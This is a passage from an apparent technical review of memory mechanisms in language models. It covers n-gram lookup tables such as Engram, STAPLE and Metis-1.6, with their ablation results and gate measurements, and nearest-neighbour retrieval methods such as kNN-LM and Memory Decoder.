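The paper's abstract emphasizes gains on long texts. After 3.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 500 billion of continued training, UltraMemV2 scored 29.5 on learning from examples in the prompt, compared with 21.6 for Seed-MoE, and 31.2 on remembering earlier rounds of a conversation, compared with 25.0. But the models weren't matched in size, since the memory model had 60 billion parameters and the MoE model had 30 billion. On questions that combine several pieces of a long text, the memory model scored only 17.7, about half the MoE model's 34.8. Huang and colleagues attribute that drop, and a large gain in looking up key-value pairs, to the architecture rather than size. They could have tested this with their 60-billion-parameter Seed-MoE model, although it had trained on less text.

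### Dividing one budget between experts and tables

Cheng and colleagues added n-gram tables, which they call Engram, to an MoE model. They kept total and active parameters constant and varied the allocation ratio ρ, the fraction of inactive parameters (total minus active) that belongs to experts. The remaining fraction, 1 − ρ, goes to the tables. At ρ = 1 the model is an ordinary MoE. Lowering ρ removes experts and adds table rows, but each token still uses the same number of experts.

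The larger of the two settings has 9.9 billion parameters, of which 993 million are active, leaving about 8.9 billion to divide between experts and tables. These counts exclude the vocabulary embeddings and the output matrix. At ρ = 1 there are 99 experts. At ρ = 0.8 the tables get about 1.8 billion parameters, and at ρ = 0.4 they get about 5.3 billion and 43 experts remain. The smaller setting has 5.7 billion total parameters and 568 million active ones. In both settings, the total is about ten times the active count.

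The loss followed a U-shaped curve as ρ changed. In the larger setting, it fell from 1.7248 for the pure MoE model to 1.7109 near ρ = 0.8, then rose as more of the budget went to the tables. At about ρ = 0.4, the mixed model only matched the pure MoE model. The curve had the same shape in the smaller setting, and the best ρ was between 0.75 and 0.8 in both.

Diminishing returns on both sides can explain the curve. When a model has 99 experts, removing a few raises the loss only slightly, and the first table rows can store very common phrases. As the tables grow, additional rows go to rarer phrases, and removing each further expert raises the loss more. The loss is lowest where these effects balance. If experts and tables were interchangeable, the loss would have stayed flat, so the curve is evidence that they serve at least partly different functions. Near ρ = 0, the model has few experts,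 and its table lookups depend only on the last few tokens.

The gain of 0.0139 corresponds to about 1.4% lower perplexity, a small improvement that requires no extra parameters or FLOPs. The exact ratio doesn't seem critical, because tables could make up to about 60% of the inactive parameters without the model doing worse than the pure MoE model.

Released models make similar choices. Based on the parameter counts in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, experts hold roughly 73% of that model's inactive parameters, and the same calculation gives 70% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. But both models are much sparser than the ones in the experiment. When generating text, the DeepSeek model has about 47 times as many total parameters as active ones.

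### Engram-27B against MoE-27B

Cheng and colleagues tested the allocation at a larger scale. They removed 17 of the 72 routed experts in each layer of MoE-27B and gave the 5.7 billion freed parameters to memory tables, which makes ρ about 74%. They trained this model and MoE-27B on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. The table also includes Engram-40B, which keeps the 55 experts per layer and enlarges the memory tables to 18.5 billion parameters.

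| Measure | What it tests | MoE-27B | Engram-27B | Engram-40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| Validation loss | Held-out text | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | Facts, many of them obscure | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
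| ARC-Challenge | School science | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| DROP | Reading with arithmetic | 55.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| C3 | Chinese reading comprehension | 60.1 | 63.6 | 61.8 |
| HumanEval | Coding | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| MBPP | Coding | 46.6 | 48.2 | 46.2 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

Engram-27B beat MoE-27B on all 27 reported benchmarks. The gain on MMLU is 3.0 points; the 3.4 in the paper's abstract is the gain on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test. Some individual gains mean little, since three points on HumanEval is only five of its 164 problems. But chance alone seems unlikely to explain 27 wins out of 27.

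Lookup tables helped reasoning more than factual recall, though one might expect the opposite. The reasoning benchmark BBH rose by 5.0 points, while the factual benchmarks TriviaQA and PopQA rose by 1.9 and 0.2. The small gains in recall make sense if knowledge depends mainly on total parameters, which were equal. Cheng and colleagues attribute the larger gains in reasoning to the tables freeing early layers for other work.

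### Long texts and larger tables

After pretraining, Cheng and colleagues trained the models for another 30 billion tokens on texts of up to 32,768 tokens. A model that is better overall also tends to handle long texts better, so a comparison after equal pretraining might only reflect Engram's better overall performance. To control for this, they included a version of Engram-27B that stopped pretraining at 46,000 steps, when its loss matched MoE-27B's at 50,000 steps. They also included a version that stopped at 41,000 steps, when its loss was still higher than MoE-27B's.

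| Test on long texts | MoE-27B, 50,000 steps | Engram-27B, 41,000 | Engram-27B, 46,000 | Engram-27B, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one planted fact | 100.0 | 99.6 | 97.6 | 99.3 |
| Finding several planted facts for several queries | 84.2 | 89.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Tracking variables through reassignments | 77.0 | 83.2 | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| Identifying the most frequent words | 73.0 | 99.6 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
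| Answering questions | 34.5 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 40.5 |

At equal loss, the model with tables found 97.0% of the facts in the multiple-query test, and the MoE model found 84.2%. The team attributes this to lookups handling nearby phrases, which lets attention concentrate on distant text. The question-answering scores fell by 6.5 points between 41,000 and 46,000 steps and then rose by three, which gives some idea of the noise.

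This benefit may not carry over to other models. In Yang and colleagues' reproduction, Engram retrieved fewer planted sentences than a plain transformer. Their model was dense and much smaller, and it is unclear which difference matters.

Engram-40B had the lowest loss of all the models, but it scored below Engram-27B on C3, HumanEval, MBPP and MATH, and below even MoE-27B on MBPP. Cheng and colleagues suspect that it needed more training, because its lead in loss was still widening when training ended. That is plausible, but the Qwen team also found that larger tables kept lowering the loss after benchmark accuracy had levelled off. Cheng and colleagues had no MoE model with 39.5 billion parameters for comparison, so it is unclear whether adding 12.8 billion parameters to the tables was better than adding them to the experts.

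The same limitation applies to the scaling law for tables. The team attached tables of increasing size, up to about 13 billion parameters, to an MoE model with 3 billion. Over the whole range the loss was close to a straight line against the logarithm of the number of slots M:

loss ≈ a − b log M

where a and b are constants. Each doubling of the table therefore lowers the loss by about the same amount, which is convenient for planning. But doubling a table of 5 billion parameters adds 5 billion more, and the formula doesn't say what those would have achieved as experts.

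The benefit of a larger memory also depends on how it is enlarged. *Tensorizing Engram* (2026) reports that adding hash heads to Engram lowered the loss only modestly, with diminishing returns. The paper's alternative builds the vectors for short and long phrases from shared components, and enlarging those components lowered the loss more consistently.

### Why tables at the input layer gained less

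OverEncoding, the input-layer design from *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, let a dense 400-million-parameter model with a 12.8-million-row table reach the same training loss as a dense 1-billion-parameter model without one. The smaller model used far fewer FLOPs, but the total parameters were not equal. Even with 1,000 numbers per row, the table would hold 12.8 billion parameters.

The design helped MoE models much less. Cheng and colleagues write that it brought no meaningful improvement there, even when the tables were added on top of the existing parameters. That slightly overstates the result, because in their own scaling test the design's loss fell as the table grew, though far more slowly than Engram's.

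The baseline must be part of the reason. A dense model can't store more in its own weights without using more compute per token, so a table gives it capacity it otherwise lacks. An MoE model already has many inactive parameters, so a table has to offer something that the experts don't.

The other part seems to be a problem of scale. In an early run, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan measured the vectors in the residual stream and found that the output of the first attention module was about ten times as large as the embedding it was added to, so the tables had little effect on the sum. The team tried multiplying the embedding by a constant, typically the square root of its number of dimensions, or normalizing it. Either change made the tables much more effective and accounts for the 0.02 reduction in loss mentioned above. Engram avoids the problem by adding its vectors at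 later layers.

### Comparisons by other teams

With this correction, Meituan's tables at the input layer beat extra experts under certain conditions. Liu and colleagues trained models with 280 million, 790 million and 1.3 billion active parameters on 300 billion tokens each, and paired every model that had tables with an MoE model of the same total size. Adding experts lowered the loss more than adding tables when the starting model had few experts. Adding tables was better when the starting model already had 12 times as many total parameters as active ones, until the tables made up about half of all parameters.

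The tables' advantage over experts grew with the model's width. With 280 million active parameters, tables lost to experts once total parameters exceeded 30 times the active ones, but with 1.3 billion they still had a clear lead at 50 times. The lead shrank with depth, markedly so beyond 20 of Meituan's double-length layers. The effect of depth is roughly what one would expect if the signal from the input fades as later layers add their outputs.

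Meituan then built LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in tables, and a matching model with additional experts instead of tables. After 1.3 trillion tokens, the model with tables scored higher on nine of 11 benchmarks, including BBH (43.7 against 38.5) and DROP (52.4 against 47.9). The gains on these two benchmarks are close to Engram's, although the design, company and training data were different. On MMLU, however, the model with tables scored 0.8 points lower than the matching model, whereas Engram-27B had gained 3.0 points.

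Zheng and colleagues, at a Beijing university and the carmaker Li Auto, ran the closest thing to an outside replication of Engram itself. They took an MoE model with 2 billion parameters, cut its routed experts from 16 to 12 and used the freed half-billion parameters for Engram. After 35 billion tokens, the average over five benchmarks rose from 51.5 to 52.3, and every benchmark improved. The result is more credible because they were also testing a rival design of their own, which reached 52.9, and had no reason to exaggerate Engram's benefits.

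It is still a small result. One of the five benchmarks is MMLU, where all the models scored about 25%, no better than guessing among four answers. The version with Engram also had about 40 million more active parameters, nearly 10% of the active total, because the matrices that process the retrieved vectors run for every token. In Engram-27B, these matrices make up less than 1%. To check that the extra computation did not explain the gains, the team removed one layer from the Lngram model, which then had fewer active parameters than the MoE model and still scored 52.1. They didn't repeat this check with Engram.

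The team also varied the share of sparse parameters given to experts in Lngram. A 75% share worked better than 65% or 85%, which agrees with Cheng and colleagues. However, the differences were under one point, and three ratios are too few to show in detail how performance changes with the share.

Other published work with Engram doesn't settle the comparison. *Forking* (2026) rebuilds a small DeepSeek-style model with Engram tables to study sudden overfitting when training repeats the same data. The developers of Metis-1.6 removed their models' n-gram tables before release because, according to *Think Twice* (2026), the trained models barely used them.

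The reliability of these comparisons depends mostly on how good the MoE baselines were. ByteDance and DeepSeek both build MoE models as products and used their in-house designs, so their baselines are probably strong. Meta's was weaker. Random variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because training a large model twice is expensive. Li and colleagues did repeat their small MoME runs, and their benchmark average typically varied by 0.2 to 1 point. A one-point difference between UltraMemV2 and Seed-MoE is therefore best read as a tie. Consistent gains of several points across many benchmarks, as with Engram-27B, are harder to attribute to chance.

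Longer training might reduce the gains. When Zheng and colleagues trained their 2-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens instead of 35 billion, Lngram's average lead over MoE on the four benchmarks common to both tests fell from about 1.5 points to 0.5. Its lead at 8 billion parameters, after training on 35 billion tokens, was 1.0 point across six benchmarks. More training may let experts learn the common phrases that a table supplies from the start. Cheng and colleagues, however, found that their largest table's advantage in loss grew with more training. Meituan trained LongCat-Flash-Lite on 11 trillion tokens, but its benchmark comparison with the model's twin stops at 1.3 trillion.

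## What the memory comes to hold

A table that improves a model's scores might store facts, common phrases or something else. Each row is a list of trained numbers, so reading the rows doesn't settle the question. To find out, researchers have removed tables from finished models, swapped rows, and measured when the gates open.

### Removing the tables

Cheng and colleagues set the output of Engram-27B's memory to zero and left all the other weights unchanged. The model kept only 29–44% of its original score on factual questions, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA. It kept 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text provided. Some reading tests are multiple choice, so guessing could account for part of the retained score, but not for 93%. The team concludes that the memory tables are the model's main store of factual knowledge.

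*Let the Gate Decide* reports the same kind of test on the two large released models. The team set every table row to zero and measured accuracy on four benchmarks. NQ-open is a version of NaturalQuestions, and CMMLU is a set of Chinese exam questions.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Tables zeroed | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Tables zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4 | 15.6 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
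| NQ-open | 32.7 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| CMMLU | 89.5 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

On PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works, DeepSeek's model lost 36.8 points, or 70% of its accuracy, and Qwen's lost 12.9 points, or a third. The answers were still well formed, but the facts were wrong. On TriviaQA, which tends to ask about better-known subjects, DeepSeek's model kept 83% of its score, while Engram-27B had kept only 29%. The main network of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is about 26 times as large as Engram-27B's, so it can presumably store most well-known facts without the memory.

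In a gentler experiment with similar results, the team compressed DeepSeek's tables to about one bit per number, which distorts the rows without removing them. Accuracy on PopQA fell by 6.2 points for the quarter of questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and by only 1.5 points for the most-viewed quarter. In Qwen's model, the loss was also smallest for the most-viewed quarter but largest for the second-least-viewed. The tables therefore seem to matter most for obscure facts. Another possible explanation is that models store obscure facts less robustly everywhere, so any disturbance destroys more of them.

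### Why removal exaggerates

Removing a memory after training overstates how much the model needed it, because the other weights adapted to its presence. If a table row already pushes the prediction after "Frankenstein" towards "Mary Shelley", the remaining error is small and training does little to store the same fact in the experts, so deleting the row removes the only good copy. Removal also gives the later layers hidden states unlike any they received in training, which can disrupt skills that the table never stored. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and therefore focus on factual recall and reading, the tasks with the clearest results.

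Training a second model without the memory gives a better estimate of what the memory contributes than removing it from a trained model. Disabling the tables cut Engram-27B's TriviaQA score by about 36 points, to less than half that of the much smaller dense model. But MoE-27B, which never had tables, scored only 1.9 points below the intact Engram-27B. MoE-27B had more experts to compensate, so the 1.9-point gap slightly understates the tables' contribution. The removal test therefore shows where Engram-27B stored its facts, but storing them didn't require tables. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has no comparable model trained without tables, so it is unclear how many of the 36.8 points such a model would recover.

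### STAPLE: tables that mathematics depends on

The removal results look very different for STAPLE, a method for adding tables to a model that has already been trained. Sadhukhan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *STAPLE*, started from OLMo-2 1B, an open dense model with 16 layers. They put a table inside the feed-forward layer of each of the first 12 layers, with one row for every token in the vocabulary. If u is the row for the current token, the layer computes

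y = (silu(xW₁) ⊙ (xW₂ + u))W₃

The original layer has the same formula without u. All the rows start at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. The silu term, which depends on the hidden state, acts as a gate by scaling each component of the row separately.

The tables add almost 10 billion parameters. After about 200 billion more training tokens, the model averaged 45.6 on ten benchmarks, compared with 44.4 for the dense model after the same amount of further training. The team then deleted all 12 tables without retraining, and the average fell to 32.2.

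| Benchmark | What it tests | Dense model | STAPLE | STAPLE, tables removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 37.8 | 40.0 | 9.0 |
| MBPP | Coding | 28.8 | 31.6 | 4.2 |
| HumanEval | Coding | 23.2 | 27.4 | 4.3 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 50.3 | 51.2 | 44.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 47.4 | 46.0 | 38.7 |

Mathematics and coding scores collapsed, while scores on the two tests that depend more on knowledge fell by about seven points each. Removing the tables also exaggerates their contribution. On GSM8K, deleting them lowered the score by 31 points, although adding them had raised it by only 2.3. On ARC-Challenge, deleting them lowered the score by seven points, even though the model with the tables had done slightly worse than its dense counterpart. Sadhukhan and colleagues note that the remaining weights had adapted to the memory.

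This conflicts less with the Engram results than it seems, because the two teams measured different things. The STAPLE benchmarks include no test of open factual recall like TriviaQA. MMLU and ARC-Challenge mostly offer four answers, so guessing earns about 25%. A mathematics solution or a program, by contrast, requires many correct tokens in a row. If removing the tables added a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, only 37% of otherwise correct 100-token solutions would remain correct. Answer length could therefore explain much of the difference between tasks, whatever the tables store.

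The tables also differ in kind, because a STAPLE row belongs to a single token and, unlike an Engram row, can't hold facts about a whole phrase. The team trained the tables in two stages, first on general web text without mathematics or code, then on a mixture chosen to improve performance on mathematics, coding and exam questions. This training probably influenced what the rows came to hold.

Swapping rows shows their contents more clearly. Sadhukhan and colleagues asked the model for the largest of five numbers but gave the word "maximum" the rows that belong to "minimum", leaving the text unchanged. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model gave a probability of 0.93 to the smallest number. With four correct examples, it gave 0.97 to the largest. The swap also affected code for finding a maximum. The model compared numbers with "<", which makes the program find the minimum, with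 probability 0.40 without examples and 0.11 with four. The unmodified model almost never made this mistake.

Swapping rows disturbs the model less than deleting them, because the model saw both rows in training. The result suggests that STAPLE's rows hold part of a word's meaning, which later layers use in their calculations and clear evidence in the context can override. In one GSM8K problem, swapping the rows for "60" with those for "120" changed the intermediate steps and the final answer to match a problem about 120.

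These rows work when they are added to the layer's own computation but not when they replace it. In STEM, an earlier design by some of the same researchers, the row u replaces xW₂ completely. When the team converted the same model to STEM, its average fell to 39.9, well below the dense model's. The team also found that the trained rows are nearly perpendicular to the average of xW₂ for the same token. This is only weak evidence that the rows store something new, because almost any two unrelated vectors with thousands of components are close to perpendicular.

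### Rare names and common phrases

Measuring the gates gives evidence about n-gram tables without damaging the model. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the gates were large at the rare title *The Pianoplayers*. When asked who wrote it, the model correctly names Anthony Burgess, but with the tables compressed to one bit per number, it names another novelist, Ellen Gilchrist.

*Let the Gate Decide* also measures how much rare phrases matter across 4,000 PopQA questions. For each lookup, it estimates how much an error in the row would change the layer's output, which depends mainly on the size of the gate and the length of the row vector. It also counts how often each row came up in a separate sample of 115 million tokens. In the first module, rows that came up more than 1,000 times accounted for 32% of the two-token lookups but only 3.8% of the estimated effect. Rows that never came up in the sample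 accounted for 14% of the lookups and 23% of the effect. These rows may still have come up in training, since the model's training text was certainly much larger than the sample. The common rows had shorter vectors as well as smaller gates.

Rarer phrases tended to have larger gates, but the strength of this tendency varied. The rank correlation between a phrase's frequency and its gate size ranged from −0.63 for two-token phrases in code to −0.02 for four-token phrases in Chinese, where −1 means the two orders are exactly opposite and 0 means they are unrelated. The sample was mostly English, so its counts for Chinese phrases are poor, which may partly explain the weaker result. Even in English, the correlation for four-token phrases was only about −0.1.

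Together with the PopQA results, these measurements are fairly good evidence that DeepSeek's tables store facts about obscure subjects. They fit less well with the selected plots for Engram-27B, where gates were also large at stock phrases such as "By the way", but Cheng and colleagues didn't measure frequency.

*A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (Lin, 2026) tested collision-free rows in a small, briefly trained model. Gate values were higher for frequent phrases than for less frequent ones, but this gap shrank as training continued, while the average gate value fell from nearly 1 to between 0.6 and 0.7.

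The two results might reflect different stages of training. Rows for common phrases get most of the early updates, so they become useful first. Once the main network has learned those phrases too, the table would be useful mostly for rare ones. Measuring the gates at intervals through a long training run would test this.

Lin suspects instead that the gates fix on the wrong phrases early and don't adjust later. In one version of the model, positions with gates above 0.8 had an average loss of 5.28, compared with 3.90 for positions with gates between 0.2 and 0.4. But the loss at a position depends heavily on how predictable the next token is. Almost anything can follow "of the", so the loss there will be high with or without a table. Showing that a gate is too large would require comparing the loss at the same position with the gate open and closed.

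Gates seem to let some unhelpful lookups through. In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the open model Qwen2.5-7B on biology and chemistry, with and without conditional memory. With memory, its accuracy on questions about laboratory protocols rose from 46% to 53%, but its accuracy on a test of understanding molecules fell from 63% to 56%. The molecule result varied by several points between runs, so some of the fall may be noise.

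### Does lookup make a network deeper?

Cheng and colleagues argue that Engram-27B reasons better because the tables leave its early layers with less work to do. They claim that this has the same effect as making the network deeper, and they support the claim with two measurements of hidden states, LogitLens and CKA.

LogitLens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, multiplies the hidden state after each layer by the model's final output matrix to predict the next token. The team measured how far each layer's prediction was from the model's final one using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The predictions of Engram-27B and Engram-40B approached their final form sooner than those of MoE-27B, and the gap was widest in the early layers.

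CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares layers of two different models, whose hidden states can't be compared number by number. Both models process the same inputs. For each layer, CKA takes the dot products between the hidden states of every pair of inputs, which form a grid. It then measures how well the grids K and L from two layers agree:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion) is large when inputs that are similar in one grid are also similar in the other. CKA is 1 when the two patterns are the same and near 0 when they are unrelated. Cheng and colleagues used the last tokens of named entities as inputs. For each layer of Engram-27B, they found the five most similar layers of MoE-27B and averaged their layer numbers, weighted by similarity. By this average, layer 5 of Engram-27B was closest to about layer 12 of MoE-27B.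 Both models have 30 layers.

That is a large shift, but neither measurement can show that the later layers do more reasoning. With LogitLens, a table can lower the divergence by improving an early prediction directly, even if the later layers gain nothing. For example, the row for "Princess of" can add a vector that points towards "Wales", much as a count of three-word phrases would predict that word. LogitLens also compares each model only with its own final prediction, so a model whose later layers did nothing would get a perfect result.

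CKA shows that two layers arrange the inputs in similar ways, which they could do after quite different computations. Layer 5 may resemble layer 12 simply because both have identified the person or place. This would support the narrower claim that lookup saves several layers of work on names. But the team tested only the ends of names, where a lookup should help most, and the result says little about the middle of a mathematical argument. (The averaging also inflates the match for the lowest layers. The average of five layer numbers can't be much below 3, so layer 1 would seem to match a deeper layer even if the two models were identical. Layer 5 doesn't have this problem.)

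A more direct test would compare a shallower model with tables to a deeper one without them. Zheng and colleagues came close to this when they removed a layer from their Lngram model, which still scored slightly higher than the full-depth MoE model. This is evidence that the tables are worth about one extra layer in a small model, far fewer than the seven that CKA suggests. Meituan's finding that tables lose their advantage over experts in deeper networks is also consistent with tables adding effective depth, since extra depth should help shallow models most. But the fading of the input signal could explain that result equally well.

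### Metis-1.6, which learned to ignore its tables

A model doesn't always learn to use its memory tables. In *Think Twice*, Giulianno Vollmer describes how the two Metis-1.6 models, which he built alone, both learned to shut out their n-gram memory. One model, Logos, has 10.2 billion parameters and had another 1.77 billion in tables. The other, Praxis, has 2.9 billion and had 0.6 billion in tables. The tables followed Engram's layout for two- and three-token phrases. Each model added the lookup result at two layers, and because both run their whole stack of layers twice for every token, the result was added at four points per token.

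After pretraining on 805 billion tokens, the average gate at each of these points was between 0.0001 and 0.0031. Fine-tuning raised the highest average to only 0.014, and the memory's contribution stayed below 1% of the size of the residual stream. When Vollmer then deleted the tables, the loss of Logos on text like the pretraining data went from 0.733898 to 0.733894 bits per byte. On fine-tuning text, both models did very slightly better without the tables, so Vollmer released the models without them, which cut the size of Logos from 24.35 to 20.80 gigabytes.

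The result is a useful control for the removal experiments. Deleting a table does no harm if the model never learned to use it, so the collapse in Engram-27B's and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy on factual questions at least shows that those models relied on their tables.

Vollmer suggests two causes. The first is redundancy. Most layers in Metis-1.6 are Mamba-2 layers, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Each contains a convolution that mixes the last four positions, so the model has already combined neighbouring tokens before the first lookup. This could make a table less useful for common phrases. Redundancy is a weaker explanation for rare names, because a convolution has far too few weights to store who wrote *The Pianoplayers*. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also uses a related layer type, Gated DeltaNet, which normally includes short convolutions, yet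 removing its tables still lowered its PopQA score by 12.9 points.

The second suggested cause is hash collisions. Each table in Logos has about 1.73 million rows, so many phrases share a row, and Vollmer argues that the resulting noise outweighed the benefit. The tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash seem to support this argument, since they have about 16 million rows each, nine times as many. Engram-27B is a problem for the argument, though, because its tables are only about 30% larger than those in Logos, and its larger vocabulary makes more than twice as many token pairs possible.

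| Model | Rows per table | Possible token pairs per row | Gate depends on retrieved rows | Effect of removing the tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metis-1.6 Logos | 1.73 million | At most 2,500 | No | Loss changed by less than 0.001 |
| Engram-27B | 2.26 million | 4,300 | Yes | Factual scores fell by 56–71% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 million | 600 | Yes | PopQA fell by 70% |

By this rough count, the two-token tables in Engram-27B were more crowded than those in Logos, yet Engram-27B still came to depend on them. Lin's experiment is also evidence against collisions as the cause, because removing them for frequent phrases didn't improve the loss. Lin's original tables had just 500,000 rows, and their gates stayed well open. However, Lin trained on about a ten-thousandth as much text, and damage from collisions might build up over a longer run.

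A third possible cause, which Vollmer doesn't discuss, is the gate. The gate in Metis-1.6 depends only on the hidden state and some trained weights, not on the retrieved rows as Engram's does. It can learn to open in contexts where lookups tend to help, but it can't adjust to the quality of the rows retrieved. If most rows are noisy, the safest setting is nearly closed everywhere. A nearly closed gate also passes back very little error signal, so it may be hard to reopen, although training algorithms such as Adam partly correct for small signals.

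Vollmer also discovered that the optimizer named in the configuration had never run and that a different algorithm had trained the attention weights, and warns that every conclusion about the architecture depends on this. Metis-1.6 differs from the DeepSeek models in its layers, gates, two passes and optimizer as well as in the size of its tables. Vollmer didn't train versions that changed one of these at a time, so the comparison of 1.73 million rows with 16 million can't isolate the effect of table size.

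For Metis-1.7, Vollmer plans tables with 50 billion parameters, about 28 times as many as in Logos, to hold rare facts. The new model will also store the table values at much lower precision and use a redesigned network. If its gates stay open, it will be hard to tell which of these changes was responsible.

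## Retrieval from stored text and stored predictions

Only more training can change what the memories described so far hold. Non-parametric memory keeps data or vectors outside the trained weights, in an indexed collection called a datastore, which the model searches while running. Adding an entry requires no training. Some datastores hold passages of text. Others hold predictions, where each entry pairs a vector for some earlier context with the token that came next. (Still others hold attention keys and values.)

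### Predicting from similar contexts

*Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) presents kNN-LM (k-nearest-neighbour language model), which adds stored predictions to an already trained language model without changing its weights.

To build the datastore, the model reads a collection of text once. At every position it saves a key, which is the vector that enters its last feed-forward layer, and a value, which is the next token. The sentence "Frankenstein is a novel by Mary Shelley" adds one entry per token. In one of these entries, the key represents "Frankenstein is a novel by" and the value is "Mary".

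To predict a token, the model computes the same kind of vector q for the current text and finds the k stored keys nearest to it (1,024 in the main experiments). A softmax over the negative distances gives each neighbour a weight, and neighbours with the same value add their weights together:

p_kNN(y) = (sum of exp(−d(q, kᵢ)) over neighbours with value y) / (sum of exp(−d(q, kᵢ)) over all neighbours)

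Here d is the squared distance between two vectors. The final prediction mixes this distribution with the model's own:

p(y) = λp_kNN(y) + (1 − λ)p_LM(y)

Suppose the text is "Frankenstein is a novel by" and the search returns three neighbours. Two have the value "Mary", at distances 1 and 2, and one has the value "Bram", at distance 2. The exponentials of the negative distances are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.135, so p_kNN is 0.79 for "Mary" and 0.21 for "Bram". Suppose the model alone gives "the" a probability of 0.30, "Mary" 0.20 and "Bram" 0.10. With λ = 0.25, "Mary" gets 0.25 × 0.79 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.35, and "Bram" gets 0.13. No neighbour has the value "the", so its probability drops to 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.23, and "Mary" becomes the top prediction.

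On Wikipedia text, kNN-LM lowered the perplexity of a 247-million-parameter model from 18.65 to 16.12. The datastore held only the model's training text, so the model had evidently not stored much of that text in its parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a model on 100 million tokens and gave it a datastore of 3 billion. Its perplexity was 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all 3 billion tokens. Changing the datastore also adapts a model to a new kind of text. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a datastore of books lowered perplexity on books from 34.8 to 20.5, though a model trained on books reached 11.9. The best λ was 0.25 for text like the training data and 0.65 for the new kind.

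The gains were largest for names, facts and near-copies of training sentences. Exact phrase matching can't replace the learned vectors, because mixing in an ordinary n-gram model improved perplexity by only about 0.2. (This doesn't conflict with the results for Engram, whose vectors pass through many later layers.)

Some of the improvement has little to do with retrieval. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that combining predictions from the last layer's attention output and feed-forward output recovers 55% of the gain without a datastore. It also reports that approximate search generalizes better than exact search, perhaps because the errors keep the model from relying too heavily on single entries.

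### Lower perplexity, but no better writing

*kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) tests whether the lower perplexity leads to better text. The datastore cut the perplexity of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 from 14.8 to 12.6. The model then continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages for 150 tokens each, with and without retrieval. Retrieval slightly raised an automatic measure of similarity to human text, from 0.773 to 0.793, but it also made the text less predictable to GPT-3, which usually indicates worse writing. Three English teachers and editors compared 45 pairs of continuations. They preferred the text written without retrieval 51% of the time and found 37% of the choices difficult.

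The mixing formula helps to explain this. With λ = 0.25, a token that no neighbour supports keeps three quarters of its probability, so its loss rises by at most 0.29. But if the model gives the right token a probability of 0.001 and all the neighbours support it, the probability rises to about 0.25 and the loss falls by 5.5, enough to offset 19 of the largest possible increases. Average perplexity can therefore fall while most predictions get worse, and in this test only 42% of tokens improved. A model generates text one token at a time, so many slightly worse predictions may matter as much as a few much better ones.

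The other problem is that perplexity tests give the model real text at every step, whereas a model writing freely has to search with its own output. As the generated text got longer, the retrieved neighbours' predictions became uncertain faster than the model's own did.

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, found a similar mismatch in larger models. A datastore of 610 million tokens, including Wikipedia text, lowered the perplexity of Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia from 10.6 to 9.7. But the model's score on Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia, fell from 23.2 to 22.5. They conclude that kNN-LM hurts reasoning, which seems a little strong, since most of the drops are under one point. The score on school mathematics fell further with Llama 2, from 14.8 to 12.1, but barely changed with Mistral.

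They also ran a test in which the right answer was always among the neighbours. Accuracy on Natural Questions about doubled, from 23.6% to 46.4%, so poor search explains a good part of the failure. Some of the remaining errors may come from how the neighbours' predictions are mixed with the model's. The team tried values of λ up to 0.3, and at 0.3 a wrong token to which the model gives a probability above 0.43 still scores highest even if every neighbour has the right one. Other questions need facts from two places. Asked for an actor who had appeared in both *Stargate SG-1* and *Twin Peaks*, the system retrieved actors from *Stargate SG-1* and didn't combine the two conditions.

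### Training a network to imitate the datastore

A kNN-LM datastore is far larger than the text it comes from. If each entry stores a vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers and uses four bytes for the token, it takes 8,196 bytes. A datastore for five billion tokens then takes about 40 terabytes before compression, and the model has to search it for every token it generates.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, use the datastore only during training. They compute p_kNN for each position in the text, leaving out the entry that the position itself created, since its value would give away the answer. Then they train a small transformer, the memory, to produce the same distribution from the text alone. The loss is

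β × KL(p_kNN ‖ p_mem) + (1 − β) × (−log p_mem(next token))

The first term penalizes differences from the neighbours' distribution, and the second is the ordinary training loss for language models. The team set β to 0.5. After training, they no longer need the datastore. The main model and the memory process the same text in parallel, and the system mixes their predictions as kNN-LM does.

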